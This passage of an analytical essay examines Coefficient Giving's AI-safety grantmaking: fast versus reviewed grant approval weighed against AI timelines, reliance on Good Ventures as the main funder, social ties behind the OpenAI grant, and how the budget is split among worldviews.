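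Coefficient Giving offers the training programme MATS as an example of what early grants can do. It gave the programme's founders $250,000 in 2019, when MATS was a student side project. The first full cohort had five fellows. Recent cohorts have had about 100, and MATS reports that more than 80 percent of its former participants now work full-time in AI safety and security. The result is impressive, although the funder chose the example. It is also better evidence for small first grants that grow with success than for giving a new organisation $160 million at the start.

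### What faster approval gains and risks

In 2016 the same two people had to approve every grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Now a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved the first $10 million for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. Staff time is the main limit on its giving, so shorter investigations let it make more grants, and applicants wait less.

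Whether a short review is wise depends on how many bad grants a longer one would catch. Suppose a funder makes 100 equal grants, of which 90 are good and ten achieve nothing. If a two-month review caught five of the bad ones and the funder gave that money to good projects instead, the number of good grants would rise from 90 to 95. The review would be worthwhile if the delay reduced the grants' value by less than about 5 percent.

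If transformative AI is three years away and a grant's value shrinks in proportion to the time left, a two-month delay for review reduces that value by nearly 6 percent, and quick approval is slightly better. If AI is 20 years away, the delay reduces the value by less than 1 percent, and the review is clearly better. So even if the projects are worth funding under long timelines, approving them quickly may not be justified.

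The case for the review is stronger if the bad grants do harm. If each one cancels out the benefit of a good one, the funder ends up with the equivalent of 80 good grants without the review and 90 with it. The review is then worth having even if AI is only three years away.

Quick approval therefore suits grants whose worst likely result is wasted money. The first grant to Tsimerman's institute seems to be one of these, because Coefficient Giving can decline to give more if the institute disappoints. A grant that might strengthen an AI company is riskier. The March letter mentions shorter reviews for lower-risk grants, and these reviews seem the right place to save time.

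Requiring more approvals might not have prevented the mistake critics see in the OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy had already visited the company, talked to its leaders and consulted other organisations before deciding. One reviewer with no ties to OpenAI might have added more than several from the same social circle.

### One main funder

The forecaster in the dispute over the AI bubble remarked that effective altruism is roughly whatever Moskovitz and Tuna fund. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) describes the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, as Coefficient Giving's main funder. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors, so Good Ventures supplied about four-fifths. If Coefficient Giving misjudges a project, few other funders can afford to correct the mistake.

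People who depend on one funder are also less willing to criticize it. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that everybody laughs at a philanthropist's jokes, even the bad ones. He thought that being someone people won't tell the truth to was one of the worst qualities a grantmaker could have.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, made a different complaint in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a 2026 conversation with Chen. He thinks full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they judge. In his view, Coefficient Giving avoided this when its grantmakers also did research and published their ideas, but they have stopped. The March letter partly supports him, since it says that three of Coefficient Giving's best-known researchers on AI strategy, including Carlsmith, left in 2025. Berger was sorry to lose them but considered it a good sign that other organisations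 could now support such research. He also said that Coefficient Giving might rebuild a research team.

Habryka wants to give donors an alternative in which several recommenders read applications and rank them by funding priority. A donor would choose which recommenders to trust and see what another $1 million would pay for before deciding how much to give. This would spread decisions among more people and make their reasoning easier to inspect. However, Habryka is promoting his own platform, and the $10 million he hoped for in the first round is about 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI in 2026.

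### Shared friends and shared assumptions

The social ties behind the OpenAI grant remain. Wiblin notes that Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, Dario Amodei's company, and Berger mentions in his letter that his wife joined MATS in December 2025. People who have worked on a subject for years will naturally know each other, but the risk to good judgement that Karnofsky admitted in 2016 is still there.

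One critic of the OpenAI grant wanted independent outsiders to re-examine every major decision in which Karnofsky and Christiano had played a part. Others called this scapegoating and pointed out that engineers learn more from accidents when investigators don't assign blame, because people then explain their mistakes freely. Another commenter replied that this works inside a company, where a manager can order an investigation, but that nobody has that kind of authority over influential grantmakers. Coefficient Giving could meet both concerns by asking outsiders to investigate the grant without assigning blame.

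Another forum writer thinks the field's shared habits of thought are the larger problem. The writer argues that when money was scarce, the main danger was funding bad projects, but now it is overlooking good ones because they don't fit the usual methods of evaluation. Funders expect applicants to say in advance what they will achieve, which favours technical research over projects such as citizens' assemblies. The writer would give small budgets to people with different backgrounds and judge the results after six to twelve months.

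One of the writer's own examples suggests that funders can support unfamiliar methods without lowering their standards. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. The resulting model was as capable as one that followed principles written by Anthropic's experts, and showed less bias. Ordinary measurements were enough to show that the method had worked, although a funder would have had to wait for them.

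### Dividing money among worldviews

To guard against mistaken priorities, Coefficient Giving divides its budget among several worldviews, or broad sets of beliefs about what does the most good. One gives most weight to people who are poor or ill today, another to farm animals, and another to preventing global catastrophes. Critics who want a wider range of ideas object that, under all of these worldviews, Coefficient Giving still judges a grant by its measurable results.

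Under ordinary expected value reasoning, almost all the money goes to the worldview on which spending does the most good. Suppose a funder finds two worldviews equally plausible, and the first dollar spent on AI does 100 times as much good by one worldview's standards as the first dollar spent on malaria does by the other's. Extra money usually does less good as spending grows, but even if the good done rises only with the square root of spending, the best split gives AI 10,000 times as much money as malaria.

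The funder can avoid this by dividing the budget according to how plausible each worldview is before considering how much is at stake. In the example, each would get half. If the first worldview is right, half the money will have gone to much less valuable work. The funder accepts that loss to avoid spending the whole budget on the basis of a claim it may be unable to check.

Coefficient Giving's history offers a practical argument for giving AI work its own staff and budget. Berger spent most of his career there on global health and American policy, and he initially doubted that AI was as important or as easy to influence as his colleagues believed. The separate staff and budget allowed those colleagues to fund projects such as MATS anyway. Dividing the money also limits the harm if AGI turns out to be far off. Coefficient Giving credits its global health grants with saving more than 100,000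 lives, a benefit that does not depend on when AGI arrives.

Coefficient Giving acknowledges that worldviews still compete for some of its money. The $1 billion it expected to commit to AI in 2026 is about as much as it directed to all causes in 2025. It says it is also significantly increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare. But it didn't specify in its September account what share of the total each will receive, so outsiders can't tell whether shorter timelines have changed how it divides money among worldviews or only the size of its budget.
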